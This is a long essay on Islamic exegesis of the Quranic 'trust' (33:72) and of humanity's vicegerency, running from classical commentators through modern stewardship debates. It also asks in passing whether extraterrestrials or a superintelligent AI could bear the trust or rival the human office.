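Many exegetes thought that God had really made the offer and had briefly given the heavens, the earth and the mountains the means to answer it. Al-Mahalli (died 1459), whose commentary appears in English on the web page *Verse. 3605*, explained that God created in them "the power of comprehension and speech". Others supposed that God had spoken to the inhabitants of the heavens, usually understood as the angels. The Baghdad exegete al-Alusi (died 1854) dismissed this idea as worthless.

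Al-Zamakhshari took the offer of the trust as a figure of speech. He pointed out that Arabic speakers often attribute speech to animals and things. In one saying, someone asks fat where it is going, and it answers that it is going to straighten what is crooked. The saying means that plumpness hides an animal's defects, and the imagined exchange conveys this more vividly than a plain statement would. In the same way, the verse conveys how heavy the trust is by picturing the largest and strongest bodies in creation as unwilling to carry it.

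Al-Zamakhshari also answered the objection that a comparison ought to refer to something familiar, whereas nobody has ever seen someone offer a trust to a mountain. He replied that people can picture an imaginary case as easily as a real one, which is all that a comparison needs. Al-Qaffal (died 976) found a parallel in Quran 59:21, where God says that if he had sent the Quran down on a mountain, the mountain would have split apart in fear of him. God adds that he makes such comparisons so that people will reflect.

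The Mauritanian scholar al-Shinqiti (died 1974) rejected all this. He argued that one may not abandon the plain meaning of scripture without evidence, and that God has given inanimate things a kind of awareness that humans do not understand. In the Quran, stones fall from fear of God (2:74) and the mountains praise him with David (21:79). In a hadith, a palm trunk that Muhammad used to lean on while preaching moans when he moves to a pulpit. These examples would not have persuaded al-Zamakhshari. *The Consideration of Some Attributes of Allah as Metaphors* notes that he also gave figurative readings of some other verses in which God converses with inanimate things.

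Al-Qaffal's parallel with 59:21 is the best argument for reading 33:72 as a figure of speech, since God himself calls the mountain in 59:21 a comparison. But 59:21 begins with "if", whereas 33:72 simply states that God offered the trust, so al-Zamakhshari has to supply the "if" himself. The literal reading keeps to the wording but requires a miracle, which is not hard to accept for an exegete who already believes that mountains praise God.

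### Carrying a trust or keeping it back

Al-Zamakhshari also gave another interpretation and did not say which he preferred. He noted that the previous verse promises success to those who obey God and his messenger, and concluded that the trust was obedience. But if the heavens refused obedience, they were rebels, which conflicts with the Quran's description of everything in the heavens and on earth as submitting to God. In 41:11 the heavens and the earth say that they come willingly.

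Al-Zamakhshari solved this problem by reinterpreting the verb "carry". A deposit, he said, rides on the trustee's back until the trustee returns it, just as Arabs say that debts ride on a debtor. Someone who is still carrying a trust has therefore failed to hand it over. On his reading, the heavens, the earth and the mountains refused to carry the trust because they discharged it, by obeying God in the way their nature allows, and only the human being kept it back. English translations in which the human being betrays the trust follow this interpretation, which al-Zajjaj (died 923) and al-Maturidi (died 944), the founder of the Maturidi school, had recorded before al-Zamakhshari.

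Coşkun finds the argument unconvincing. Al-Zamakhshari shows that some Arabic verbs can be used in such a roundabout way, but gives no example of "carry a trust" meaning "betray a trust". The lexicographer al-Azhari (died 980) had offered one from a pre-Islamic poet, who warns that anyone who keeps returning one trust and carrying another will be weighed down by deposits. But Abu Hayyan (died 1345) pointed out that the line makes equally good sense if the person takes on one trust after another. Coşkun adds that the Quran uses "carry" both for sins (16:25) and for responsibilities (24:54), so the meaning depends on what is carried. Without a clear example from the period, he prefers the ordinary sense.

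His criticism seems fair, and most exegetes and translators have kept to the ordinary sense. But the minority reading would change the position of humans considerably. All of creation would have received the trust, and only humans, the one creature able to break it, would have failed to keep it.

### Why the refusal was not a sin

If God really made the offer, the heavens appear to have refused him, as Iblis did. Al-Razi argued that the cases differ because God commanded the prostration before Adam but only offered the trust. He also argued that Iblis refused because he thought too highly of himself, whereas the heavens, the earth and the mountains thought too little of themselves, as their fear shows. Similarly, in the report from Ibn Abbas, they were reluctant out of reverence for God's religion, in case they failed to uphold it, and did not mean to disobey.

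Al-Qurtubi went further, in a passage that al-Qahwaji quotes, and held that the offer was a choice for the heavens, the earth and the mountains but an obligation for the human being. The verse mentions an offer only to them and then says that the human being carried the trust, so it leaves open whether humans had a choice. Al-Qurtubi may have been thinking of the duties themselves, which no Muslim jurist regards as optional. If he is right, humans never had the option to refuse, and the argument that they may give up the trust because they accepted it freely loses its premise. The commentary *Tanwir al-miqbas*, also on *Verse. 3605*, instead has Adam accept the possibility of both reward and punishment, which sounds more like consent.

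### "Unjust and ignorant"

The verse then calls the human being unjust and ignorant, even though he alone accepted the trust. This was hardest to explain for exegetes who thought the human being was Adam, because Muslims regard him as a prophet. Al-Mahalli wrote that Adam was unjust to his own soul because of what he had taken on, and ignorant of the responsibility that came with it. *Tanwir al-miqbas* mentions another opinion, that Adam was unjust in eating from the forbidden tree.

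Others applied the words "unjust and ignorant" only to bad people. According to al-Zajjaj, al-Hasan al-Basri took them to mean unbelievers and hypocrites, who carried the trust and did not fulfil it. Al-Zajjaj agreed, because the next verse mentions the punishment of hypocrites and idolaters, and because nobody could call prophets unjust and ignorant. The Ottoman jurist Abu al-Su'ud (died 1574) also excluded the prophets. He read the phrase as advance notice that humans would not live up to what they had accepted, which was true of most of them.

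Sufis, the mystics of Islam, tended to see the trust as a capacity to know God. Al-Qahwaji quotes a work attributed to Ibn Arabi (died 1240) that describes the trust as room for this knowledge, and says the heavens and the earth had no such room. Al-Ghazali likewise thought that every human heart was fit to receive it. If the trust is a gift of this kind, accepting it was not a crime, and the Quran's description of humans as unjust and ignorant needs another explanation.

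Al-Alusi, who often included Sufi interpretations in his commentary, read the description of the human being as unjust and ignorant as praise. In this reading, he was unjust to himself because he made himself ready for something immense, and ignorant of himself because he saw only an animal that eats, drinks and mates. Had he been more careful or better informed, he would have refused as the mountains did, so the two faults made it possible for him to carry the trust. They are virtues in those who honour the trust and vices in those who betray it.

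This is hard to accept as the plain meaning of the words. Elsewhere in the Quran God punishes injustice, and the next verse, 33:73, turns immediately to punishment. But al-Alusi does explain why God let such a creature have the trust at all, which the harsher readings leave puzzling.

### What the holder needs

A creature that takes on duties in return for reward and punishment has to understand the terms. In al-Hasan's version, the heavens, the earth and the mountains all ask what the trust involves before they answer, and in al-Mahalli's, God gives them comprehension so that they can. The creature also has to be able to disobey. Al-Sha'rawi says that the heavens and mountains follow the laws God made for them and do not disobey, so they would have had nothing to be tested on unless God had changed them. Finally, the creature has to be there to face judgement, and the reward or punishment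 has to matter to it, because the threat of punishment would mean little to something that could neither suffer nor lose anything.

Reason provides understanding, but not free choice or accountability. A being might understand God's commands perfectly and be unable to break them, as many Muslims believe of the angels. Free choice requires some understanding of the options, but does not by itself make anyone answerable for the result. Ibn Kathir's answer, taklif, includes understanding, choice and accountability, which is a reason to prefer it. If the trust is knowledge of God, as the Sufis held, the holder needs a heart that can receive such knowledge, and it is much harder to tell from outside whether a creature has one. In the Shi'i answer, the holder must be loyal to the right leader, which requires understanding and choice but adds a test that is hard to apply to mountains.

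Jinn, who are also under taklif, seem to meet all these conditions except perhaps the Sufi one. Several Muslim scholars have argued that machines do not.

Strength is neither necessary nor sufficient for bearing the trust. Abu al-Su'ud chose the heavens and the mountains as models of power and hardness, and said that even they would have shrunk from the trust, while the human being took it on with a weak body and little strength. A superintelligence's power, however great, would therefore not qualify it for the trust.

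A superhuman AI might be better suited to the trust in another respect, since its strength would lie in intelligence, and understanding is one of the conditions for holding the trust. Al-Zamakhshari's reading of the verse doesn't bear on this, because his mountains are only large and strong. The literal reading does, because on that reading God gave the heavens enough understanding to weigh the offer, and they used it to decline. More understanding might make a creature better able to hold the trust, or only more reluctant to accept it.

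### Can the trust be passed on?

Islamic law has well-developed rules about trusts of a more ordinary kind. They start from 4:58, in which God commands people to return trusts to their owners. Commentators often connect the verse with the key of the Kaaba, the shrine in Mecca, which Muhammad gave back to the man whose family had kept it. The Saudi exegete al-Sa'di used 4:58 in explaining 33:72. In his view, people owe one kind of trust to God and another to each other, and must fulfil both.

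The commentary attributed to al-Qummi also connects the two verses. It takes 4:58 as a command to each Imam to hand the imamate to the next, and cites this as proof that the trust in 33:72 is the imamate. On this account an Imam does pass the trust on, but only to the person God has designated, not to whoever seems most able.

In Islamic law, a deposit is property left with someone for safekeeping. The trustee must pay for its loss only if he was negligent or exceeded his authority. In the *Hidaya*, a manual of the Hanafi school of law, al-Marghinani (died 1197) allows him to keep the deposit with members of his household. If he gives it to an outsider without permission and it is lost, he is liable, because the owner agreed only to his keeping it and people differ in trustworthiness. Al-Marghinani makes an exception for emergencies, such as a fire in the trustee's house. Shafi'i jurists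 are stricter and can hold him liable even for leaving it with his wife or son.

The Hanafis also disagreed about whom the owner could sue. Abu Hanifa (died 767) allowed a claim only against the original trustee. His pupils Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani also allowed a claim against the outsider, who could then recover the money from the original trustee, so the original trustee bears the loss under both views.

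None of the exegetes whom Coşkun and al-Qahwaji quote applies these rules to 33:72, so the comparison is this reference's own. Al-Zamakhshari comes closest with his image of a deposit that rides on the trustee's back, but he is explaining a verb and does not discuss third parties. Rouihem (2024), in *Honesty in succession and contemporary challenges*, calls the human being a guardian of the earth and not its owner. The Moroccan philosopher Taha Abderrahmane has built an ethics of trusteeship on this idea. Rouihem's article is slight and misnumbers several of the verses it cites, but the distinction matters for a transfer because a guardian, unlike an owner, may not give the property away.

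If the comparison holds, humans who delegate what God entrusted to them would still have to answer for it, however capable their substitute. Al-Marghinani does not excuse a trustee for handing goods to a neighbour who could keep them more securely. His exception for emergencies might excuse some transfers, but only while the danger lasted and the trustee had no safer way to protect the goods.

The comparison with a deposit fails in places, however. Either party can end a contract of deposit at will, so an ordinary trustee who no longer wants the responsibility can return the goods. If God imposed the trust on humans, as al-Qurtubi held, they cannot return it. People can also transfer goods more freely than duties. Most jurists let a person who is too ill to travel send someone else on the pilgrimage to Mecca, but nobody can perform another living person's daily prayers. If the trust is reason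 or free choice, it may be impossible to hand over, since someone who lets another person decide has still chosen to do so.

Al-Qurtubi records one story, without naming its source, in which God told the dying Adam to offer the trust to the rest of creation. Adam did, and only his children accepted it.

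## Are humans the highest creatures? The dispute over angels and what it means for the office

Muslim theologians argued for centuries about whether humans rank above angels. God made Adam khalifa and told the angels to prostrate before him, which suggests that humans rank higher. Shoaib Ahmed Malik, in *Houston, al-Rāzī Has a Problem* (2025), sorts the theologians into three camps. The Shi'a and most Ash'aris placed prophets and righteous humans above the angels. The Muslim philosophers who followed Aristotle placed the angels higher, as did the Mu'tazila and two Ash'aris who disagreed with most of their school, al-Halimi (died 1012) and al-Baqillani (died 1013). Others declined to decide, including al-Tilimsani (died 1291), Taj al-Din al-Subki (died 1370) and al-Taftazani (died 1390).

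The theologians who ranked humans above angels did not mean every human. On al-Hasan al-Basri's reading, a murderer could be khalifa, but the Ash'ari claim about rank does not cover him. Even among humans, then, someone could hold the office without the rank.

Al-Tilimsani thought the question was hard because settling it by reasoning would require listing the virtues of both sides, knowing how God values them, comparing them in number and quality, and letting strengths in one respect make up for defects in another. He thought only a decisive text could settle it, and that neither side had one. Al-Subki added that nobody has to hold a view and that silence is safer. Al-Tilimsani's caution applies equally to comparing humans with a superintelligence, since intelligence would be only one of the virtues to compare.

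### Al-Razi's replies

Al-Razi, an Ash'ari, eventually concluded that angels are superior to humans. In his *Compendium* he argued that humans were superior. In *The Book of Forty Discussions on Theology* he leaned towards the angels but gave no final verdict. In *The Sublime Objectives in Metaphysics*, probably his last theological work, he ranked the angels higher without reservation, and remarked that anyone who disagreed must imagine them as birds flying in the sky. Malik thinks al-Razi wavered because he was an eclectic thinker who drew on both kalam and the philosophy of Avicenna. Malik mostly follows an abridgement of *The Sublime Objectives* by al-Khunaji (died 1248), checking it against the full work where necessary, so his account is a reliable guide to al-Razi's conclusions but omits many of the objections and counter-objections.

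The argument for human superiority starts from the story of Adam. The angels prostrated before him, and Iblis complained that God had honoured Adam above him (17:62), which suggests the prostration was a mark of rank. God also made Adam khalifa, taught him names that the angels did not know, and chose him "over all the worlds" (3:33). Al-Razi answered each of these points, usually by arguing that it applied only to the earth.

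Al-Razi argued that only the angels stationed on earth prostrated to Adam. The command in 2:34 is addressed to "the angels" in general, but exegetes accept that one verse can restrict the general wording of another. Al-Razi found such a restriction in 7:206, where those who are near God glorify him "and to Him they prostrate". The Arabic puts "to Him" before the verb, a word order that can mean "to Him alone". If the angels of heaven prostrate to God alone, he reasoned, they cannot have prostrated to Adam.

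This is the weakest of his replies. Muslims generally hold that the prostration to Adam was a gesture of respect made in obedience to God, not worship. Angels who worship God alone could still have made the gesture, so 7:206 need not exclude them. The Quran also says that the angels prostrated "all of them together" (15:30), which al-Razi has to take to mean all the angels on earth.

Al-Razi's reply about the vicegerency is much stronger. God said that he was placing a khalifa *on earth*, so the appointment shows nothing about Adam's standing in heaven. The governor of an island has authority over the islanders, but his title does not place him above the king's ministers in the capital. Al-Razi added that the earth is insignificant beside the heavens. This point is weaker, because the size of a territory is a poor measure of the person who governs it, but he does not need it. The words "on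 earth" are enough to show that Adam's office does not imply a rank above all creatures.

Al-Razi treated Adam's knowledge in the same way. He agreed that Adam knew more than the angels on earth, but saw no evidence that he knew more than the angels of heaven. He considered Muhammad the pupil of the angel Gabriel, who brought him the Quran. He took "the worlds" in 3:33 to mean the inhabitants of the earth. The Quran does use the phrase loosely. In 2:47 God says that he preferred the Israelites over the worlds, and exegetes commonly restrict this to the people of the Israelites' own time.

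Defenders of human superiority also argued that human obedience is worth more because it is difficult. Angels have no appetites to overcome, whereas people have to worship God when they are hungry, tired or tempted. Al-Razi replied that a baker works hard for his food and clothing while a ruler gets them without effort, yet nobody concludes that the baker ranks higher. Similarly, someone who struggles to stay well is not better off than someone who is always healthy. These examples show that effort does not always raise a person's standing, but they concern comfort and health, where effort is only a means to something else. In moral matters, people often admire the effort itself. A recovering alcoholic who refuses a drink may deserve more credit than someone who never wanted one.

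Even so, al-Razi did not deny that Adam was God's khalifa. He thought highly of the human office but believed that other creatures outrank humans.

### More intelligent extraterrestrials

The dispute over angels returned in the twenty-first century, when Muslim scholars began to ask what the discovery of intelligent extraterrestrials would mean for Islam. Malik and the historian Jörg Matthias Determann edited a book on the subject, *Islamic Theology and Extraterrestrial Life* (2024). In Geeska's interview *Islam isn't hostile to the idea of aliens beyond earth* (2024), Determann recalls that the contributors disagreed about whether humans are special. Those who thought humans are special cited their stewardship of the earth and the angels' prostration, two of the arguments that al-Razi tried to answer.

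Al-Shawaf (2024), in *Religion and Science … Fiction?*, asked Malik whether core Islamic beliefs would survive contact with extraterrestrials more intelligent than humans. Malik thought they would, although Muslims might have to reconsider humanity's place in creation. He pointed out that "the best of creation" could refer to spiritual capacity, intelligence or morality, and that creatures could rank differently on each.

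Muzaffar Iqbal concluded in 2018 that other creatures might surpass humans in intellectual or spiritual rank. According to Malik, he relied on 17:70, in which God prefers the children of Adam to "much" of what he has created, which honours humans without placing them above everything. Al-Razi had gone further, treating the verse's failure to place humans above angels as evidence that angels were higher. Iqbal's use of the verse is safer, because it does not rank any other creature above humans.

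Hamza Karamali, a contributor to the 2024 book, argued that extraterrestrials might exist but could not outrank humans. He based this on humanity's khilafa and on taskhir, creation's service to humans. He puts the claim more cautiously in the University of Nottingham's *Pre and Post-Darwinian Perspectives on Islamic Theological Anthropology* (2023), a booklet of conference abstracts, where he calls humans God's "most important and potentially most superior creation". "Potentially" probably reflects the traditional view that people have to earn their rank by faith and conduct. *Islam on Aliens*, by Spahic Omer, also connects the office with rank, describing the human being as both God's vicegerent on earth and the climax of creation.

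Al-Razi's reply works against Karamali's argument from khilafa, since holding an office on earth is not evidence about creatures on other planets. It works less well against his argument from taskhir, because 45:13 covers everything in the heavens as well as on earth. But a creature that serves another is not always the lower one. A doctor serves her patients, and in Islamic belief angels guard people and record their deeds. Al-Razi counted this record-keeping as a sign that angels are superior, because God had set them over humans as supervisors. Karamali would need a further reason to think that whatever benefits humans must rank below them.

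Malik sets out how extraterrestrials could fit into each of the older positions, without choosing a side. Whether angels or humans rank first, extraterrestrials could rank second or third. A theologian who declines to rank humans and angels can leave extraterrestrials unranked too. Malik also finds in al-Razi's work a scale that ranks creatures of any kind by their knowledge, devotion, freedom from bodily limits and nearness to God, so greater intelligence alone would not put a creature at the top. Al-Razi ranked some angels above others in this way. Extraterrestrials with enough of these qualities could then rank above humans, though Malik calls this speculative, and al-Razi did not write about them.

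Rabbani makes a similar point in *Do We Believe that Aliens Exist*, a popular religious answer to a Muslim who worried that aliens able to reach the earth must be much more intelligent than humans. He said that human honour rests on knowing, obeying and loving God, and cited 49:13, which says that the most honoured people are those most mindful of God. This answers the worry about intelligence, but it does not guarantee humans the highest rank, because al-Razi used the same verse to argue that angels, who never stop fearing God, are nobler than humans.

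Al-Maturidi may have avoided the problem by reading these verses in terms of human needs and interests, not as a ranking of creatures. In the University of Nottingham booklet, David Solomon Jalajel argues that al-Maturidi usually explained human distinction this way and did not make absolute claims about humanity's place in creation. Jalajel includes the story of the khalifa, the offer of the trust and 17:70 among the passages al-Maturidi read this way. A parent can tell a child "I have given you the best room" without comparing it with every room in the city. If these verses are meant in a similar way, the discovery of a superior creature would not contradict them.

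Twelver philosophers tied the office much more closely to human abilities. In *A Broader Perspective on "Humans"*, Ansar and Haider (2023) explain that in this tradition humans are God's vicegerents among all creatures because they have a unique spirit, which gives them consciousness and the ability to understand reality. The article defines "human" by such traits, not by body or planet, and concludes that the word could apply to some extraterrestrials, perhaps including life not based on carbon. A non-human rival for the office with such traits would then count as human in the philosophical sense. The article does not extend this to machines. A machine would meet the definition only if it had the right kind of spirit, and intelligent behaviour might not prove that it did.

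### Superior minds on earth

If the office does not depend on rank, a more intelligent creature does not in itself threaten the human office. Al-Razi believed that Gabriel had always known more than any human, yet Adam was still khalifa. Humans could learn that one or many other kinds of creature are more intelligent than they are and still hold the commission that God gave them.

Sunni jurists had reached a similar conclusion about caliphs. Al-Mawardi reports that most jurists and theologians accepted a caliph even if a better candidate was available, provided he met the conditions for the position. Twelver Shi'is reject this because they believe the Imam must be the most excellent person of his time. A Muslim who applied the Twelver rule to humanity would have more reason to worry about a superior mind. Under the Sunni rule, humans would still have to remain fit for their duties, but they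 would not have to be better at them than anyone else.

Al-Razi wrote about angels, while the modern authors in this dispute write about extraterrestrials. Malik mentions AI only in passing, although Yusuf Çelik had compared AI with angels in 2023. Al-Razi's reply relies on the distance between heaven and earth, which makes a manufactured mind a harder case. Malik suggests that extraterrestrials might hold similar offices on their own worlds, and asks whether humans would exceed their commission by settling on Mars. But a superintelligence would run on computers on earth, where God appointed the khalifa, so al-Razi could not separate its domain from Adam's.

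Al-Razi's other replies may make the difficulty worse. He agreed that Adam knew more than the angels on earth, and that they prostrated before him. This could suggest that the khalifa has to be the most knowledgeable creature *on earth*. That restriction would rule out comparing humans with Gabriel but not with a machine on earth, so a machine that knew more than humans would be a serious rival. Al-Razi did not draw this conclusion, and he brought up Adam's knowledge only to limit what it proved.

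Karamali's argument from taskhir might work better for superhuman AI than it did for extraterrestrials. People would have built the machine from metals, sand and electricity, all of which 45:13 includes among the things God has made serviceable to them. One could argue that the finished machine is serviceable too, however intelligent it becomes. This would be a claim about what the machine is for, and people might still fail to control it, as they sometimes fail to control fire, which is also serviceable to them.

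Jinn are a partial precedent for superhuman AI, because they share the earth with humans and can do things that humans cannot. In 27:39 a powerful jinni under the command of Solomon, David's son, offers to bring him the Queen of Sheba's throne before he can rise from his seat. But the Quran does not portray jinn as wiser than humans. In 34:14 they keep working for Solomon because they have not noticed that he is dead. God chose Adam over better-behaved angels, and might equally have chosen him over an earthly creature that knew more than he did, but the story in sura 2 contains no such creature.

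## Stewardship and its critics, from the 1880s to the 2020s

Al-Razi could honour Adam as khalifa and still rank Gabriel above him, because he did not treat the office as a reward for ability. Many modern Muslim writers have come closer to treating it that way. They asked what the khalifa is supposed to do, and usually answered that humans should develop the earth and look after it, which people can do well or badly.

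Medieval authors often mentioned humanity's vicegerency, but hardly any studied it as a subject in its own right, and it stayed vague. Chauki Lazhar of Qatar University makes this point in *Vicegerency in Islamic Thought and Scripture* (2023), which Mehdi Berriah summarised at length in a review. The North African historian Ibn Khaldun (died 1406) treated vicegerency as a fact about human beings rather than a task. Lazhar thinks modern reformers made it a task because they wanted an Islamic alternative to Western materialism, and that comparing civilisations led them to focus on what civilisations build. The notes to one of his lectures, Madrasa Discourses' *Islamic Vicegerency*, add that Muslims needed a broader guide to conduct than piecemeal rulings on what is permitted.

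### Mastery through knowledge

Muhammad Abduh (1849–1905), an Egyptian scholar and later grand mufti, did much to give the role of vicegerent practical content. In the 1880s he translated into Arabic an attack on materialism by his teacher Jamal al-Din al-Afghani, who held that religion had taught people to see man as an earthly angel, the noblest of creatures. In his later lectures on the Quran in Cairo, Abduh explained what this nobility consisted of. His pupil Rashid Rida (died 1935) wrote up the lectures and continued them as *Tafsir al-Manar*.

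In that commentary, Abduh begins his reading of 2:30 with human weakness. People are born feeble and knowing nothing. Other creatures have the abilities they need, but those abilities are fixed, whereas humans have no set limit to what they can want, learn or do, which Abduh says makes them God's khalifa on earth. His examples are barren land that people have made fertile and a mandarin, the *yusuf efendi*, which he says God created by human hands. He also suggests that the angels' prostration may be a picture of the forces of nature, which humans can learn to use. Al-Razi had discussed the same scene as a question of rank, while Abduh's version is closer to a description of engineering.

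Rida extended the role to politics. AL-Naimi (2025), in *The Caliph and Succession in the Light of the Holy Qur'an*, cites his view that khilafa includes government, legislation and organisation. Rida also rejected the story that jinn had lived on earth before Adam, which Lazhar notes he attributed to Persian and Greek mythology. Without the jinn, Adam had no obvious predecessor, which made it easier to defend reading *khalifa* as "deputy" rather than "successor".

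The Indian poet and philosopher Muhammad Iqbal (1877–1938) also began with knowledge. In his lectures *The Reconstruction of Religious Thought in Islam* (1930), he interpreted the names God taught Adam as the power to form concepts, by which people grasp things. But he prized the free self even more. He thought the Quran was clear that man, "with all his faults", is meant to represent God on earth, and that man became the trustee of a free personality at his own risk (33:72). His Persian poem *Secrets of the Self* (1915) makes the role harder to reach, since a person becomes God's vicegerent only after learning obedience and then self-control.

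### A share for every believer

Abu al-A'la Mawdudi (1903–1979), who founded the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami in British India, based his theory of the state on the khalifa. In *The Political Theory of Islam*, a 1939 lecture, he argued from Qur'an 24:55 that God had promised vicegerency to the whole community of believers, not to any family or class. On this view, every believer is God's khalifa, and believers delegate their share of the vicegerency to a ruler, who answers to them as well as to God. In *Islamic Way of Life*, Mawdudi compared the khalifa to the manager of an estate, who does not own it and must run it as the owner instructs. According to a hostile account on the website islam.wiki, he regarded the democratic claim that the people are the final source of law as *shirk*, the sin of giving God partners, because he held that God alone is sovereign.

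Sayyid Qutb (1906–1966), an Egyptian writer whom Nasser's government executed, combined Mawdudi's politics with something like Abduh's confidence. In his commentary *In the Shade of the Quran*, he wrote on 2:30 that God was handing the new creature the reins of the earth so that humans would discover and use its energies and raw materials. He concluded that a human being is worth more than any material thing. He complained that materialist doctrines, in which the means of production drive history, shrank the human role and enlarged the machine's. In *Milestones* (1964), he described Muslim societies that lived under man-made law as *jahiliyya*, the word for the ignorance of Arabia before Islam. On this view, the khalifa's duty was to establish God's rule, which some of Qutb's more radical admirers took to justify force.

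islam.wiki asks a good question about both men's theories, which is who the deputies are. If all humans are, nobody has a special right to rule in God's name. If only those who know God's law are, the scholars rule, and the ordinary believer's share is worth little.

In *The Vicegerency of Man and the Witness of the Prophets* (1979), Muhammad Baqir al-Sadr (1935–1980), an Iraqi Shi'i jurist whom Saddam Hussein's government executed, held that God gave vicegerency to humanity as a whole, and that a people's right to govern itself comes from this. Prophets, then the Imams and then senior jurists act as witnesses, who watch over the community and correct it when it strays. In lectures on the Quran from the same period, al-Sadr also equated the vicegerency of 2:30 with the trust of 33:72, using the first term for what God gives and the second for the same gift as humans receive it. He took the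 offer of the trust to describe how God made human beings, so they could not have refused it. This removes the apparent conflict between an appointment and an offer, but it also makes the offer much less like a real one.

### From master to caretaker

By the 1960s, the mastery that Abduh had admired was beginning to look dangerous. *Genealogy of Islamic Environmental Ethics and its Theoretical Features* (Chubachi 2023) traces the environmental reading of vicegerency to Seyyed Hossein Nasr (born 1933), an Iranian philosopher who had studied physics at MIT and the history of science at Harvard. In lectures at the University of Chicago in 1966, published in 1968 as *The Encounter of Man and Nature*, Nasr blamed polluted air and ruined landscapes on a science that no longer treated nature as sacred. He argued that humans are nature's masters and custodians only because they are God's vicegerents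 and the instruments of his will. In *Who is Man?*, an essay for a world exhibition, he wrote that modern man had conquered the earth and was on the verge of destroying it. According to *Islamic Environmental Ethics* (Sievers), Nasr considered the destruction of nature a failure to be fully human.

When critics asked Nasr how much use of nature he would allow, he answered that dominion is legitimate only under God's law but, as Chubachi observes, did not spell out what that meant. Other Muslims tried to. In 1983, four professors in Saudi Arabia published a set of Islamic principles for conservation, with support from the Saudi government and the International Union for Conservation of Nature. They described humans as successors whom God had put on the earth conditionally, to use it without owning it, though they did not use the word khalifa. There is little sign that governments took much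 notice of the principles.

The Sri Lankan activist Fazlun Khalid (born 1932) drew on both Nasr and a later edition of the Saudi report, and in 1994 he set up an Islamic environmental foundation in Britain. It has worked on marine conservation in Zanzibar and forests in Sumatra, using *hima*, an old Arabian system for protecting pasture and water. According to Sievers, Khalid treats stewardship as a "responsibility principle", one of four principles on which he bases environmental ethics.

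The idea has since become commonplace. In 2015, Muslim scholars and leaders from twenty countries issued a declaration on climate change that appealed to the world's 1.6 billion Muslims as caretakers of the earth on God's behalf. An essay in Critical Muslim describes the idea that humans are God's vicegerents, and therefore nature's stewards, as one of the main rallying cries of environmentalists in the Islamic world. Action has been less consistent. In Istanbul in 2009, Muslim leaders announced a seven-year plan that included greener pilgrimages and Islamic labels for environmentally friendly products. Chubachi reports that they had not achieved it by 2017, and found no notable successor to it, though individual mosques and governments have continued parts of it.

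### The case against God's deputy

Jaafar Sheikh Idris (1931–2025), a Sudanese philosopher who taught in Riyadh and later in Virginia, challenged the whole doctrine in a 1990 article, "Is Man the Vicegerent of God?" According to islam.wiki's *Editorial Introduction* to his work, Idris argued that the Quran often uses khalifa for people who simply come after others, and that the word does not imply that they act as God's deputies. In his reading of the Quran, sovereignty belongs to God alone, and humans are God's servants, who owe him obedience and depend on him. They may hold the earth in trust, but a trustee cannot change the terms of the trust or claim the owner's authority for a programme of his own. Idris supported Islamic government and objected only to basing it on human vicegerency.

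The introduction is unsigned, and the accompanying chapters give the wrong Arabic plural in several verses, so the site is an unreliable guide to Idris's own wording. The islam.wiki chapter on the Quranic verses still makes one argument worth considering, which is that if khalifa meant God's authorised representative, it would be odd for the angels to expect him to shed blood. God also replies by appealing to his own knowledge, without mentioning any delegated authority. Al-Qurtubi, however, had taken the same bloodshed as the reason the earth needed a khalifa.

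The site also exaggerates the distance between Idris and Mawdudi. Mawdudi denied that humans were sovereign, and neither his estate manager nor Idris's trustee may change the owner's instructions. The two men differ over whether humans may claim to act in God's name, which matters a great deal to people living under a government that makes that claim.

Some critics go further and call the doctrine an innovation of Abduh and Rida, unknown to Muhammad and the first three generations of Muslims. Lazhar answers with sayings that Muslims attribute to Muhammad, his companions and their successors. These sayings are uncertain evidence of seventh-century opinion, but they are enough to show that Abduh did not invent the doctrine. Al-Tabari had recorded the idea of a khalifa who judges on God's behalf almost a thousand years earlier, and Abduh's contribution was to set out the khalifa's duties.

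Lazhar also replies to the view that khalifa means only "successor", arguing that generations of other creatures had followed one another long before Adam without God summoning the angels to tell them about it. If he did so for Adam, he must have meant something more. This is a good argument against al-Hasan al-Basri, who thought khalifa referred to Adam's children succeeding one another. It is weaker against those who thought humans had replaced the jinn, because the arrival of a new kind of creature might well deserve an announcement. *The Thematic Domain of Human Succession from God* defends the deputy reading differently, arguing that a successor must have the same attributes as the one he succeeds. That would not satisfy anyone who agrees with Ibn Taymiyya that an ever-present God cannot have a deputy.

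The Pakistani scholar Javed Ahmad Ghamidi rejects both "successor" and "deputy" as translations of khalifa. Saleem, in *The Baseless Doctrine of Vicegerency of Man*, follows him in taking the word to mean someone with power and authority. Saleem argues that khalifa could have stopped implying a predecessor, just as the word for an heir can also mean simply an owner. This would explain why God calls the people of Ad khalifas after the people of Noah, although centuries and much of Arabia separated them. It would also explain why God gives David the title individually and, in 24:55, promises believers the position, when the doctrine of vicegerency holds that every human has it from birth.

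Saleem also argues that, grammatically, khalifa in the sense of "successor" would need a definite article or a second noun to show whose successor is meant. This cannot be right as stated, since al-Tabari and many other experts in Arabic took the same indefinite noun to mean a successor. Saleem's point about 24:55 is much stronger, and awkward for Mawdudi, who relied on that verse, though one could answer that God promises believers power on earth in addition to a responsibility they already share with everyone else.

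### Whether the khalifa outranks the animals

Whereas Idris was concerned with the relation between humans and God, Sarra Tlili, who teaches Arabic at the University of Florida, examined the relation between humans and other animals in *Animals in the Qur'an* (2012). She argues that readers bring a belief in human superiority to the Quran and then find it there. In her view, the word khalifa does not imply superiority, since people who come after others, or who hold power on earth, are not better creatures for it. Nor does taskhir, because the animals that serve humans remain under God's control and are not subject to human wishes. She points to verses in which animals and birds form communities like human ones (6:38) and every creature knows its own way of praying (24:41). The Quran dwells on what creation does for people, she argues, because people are its audience.

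Her argument about the word is convincing, because the Quran also applies its plurals to peoples such as Ad, whom God destroyed. The rest of Adam's story is harder to reconcile with her view, because God teaches him the names and has the angels prostrate before him. Al-Razi's reply that this concerned only the earth does not defend the animals' standing, since they live there. His distinction between an office and a rank could still apply to them, because a governor need not be better than those he governs.

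Defenders of stewardship usually reply that the charge of human supremacy rests on a misuse of the idea. Rakhmat (2022) calls it a common misunderstanding. Sehlawi (2020), in *Revisiting Khilāfah (Stewardship) in the Age of Environmentalism*, blames the word's political history and proposes removing the associations it picked up from the caliphate.

Schmidt and Lala offer a fuller answer in *Theological Anthropology*, drawing on the Andalusian mystic Ibn Arabi. He believed that all creatures display names of God, such as the Merciful or the Mighty, but that only humans can display them all. People are therefore akin to the rest of nature. They also have the potential for a higher rank, which they realise by protecting what God has put in their care.

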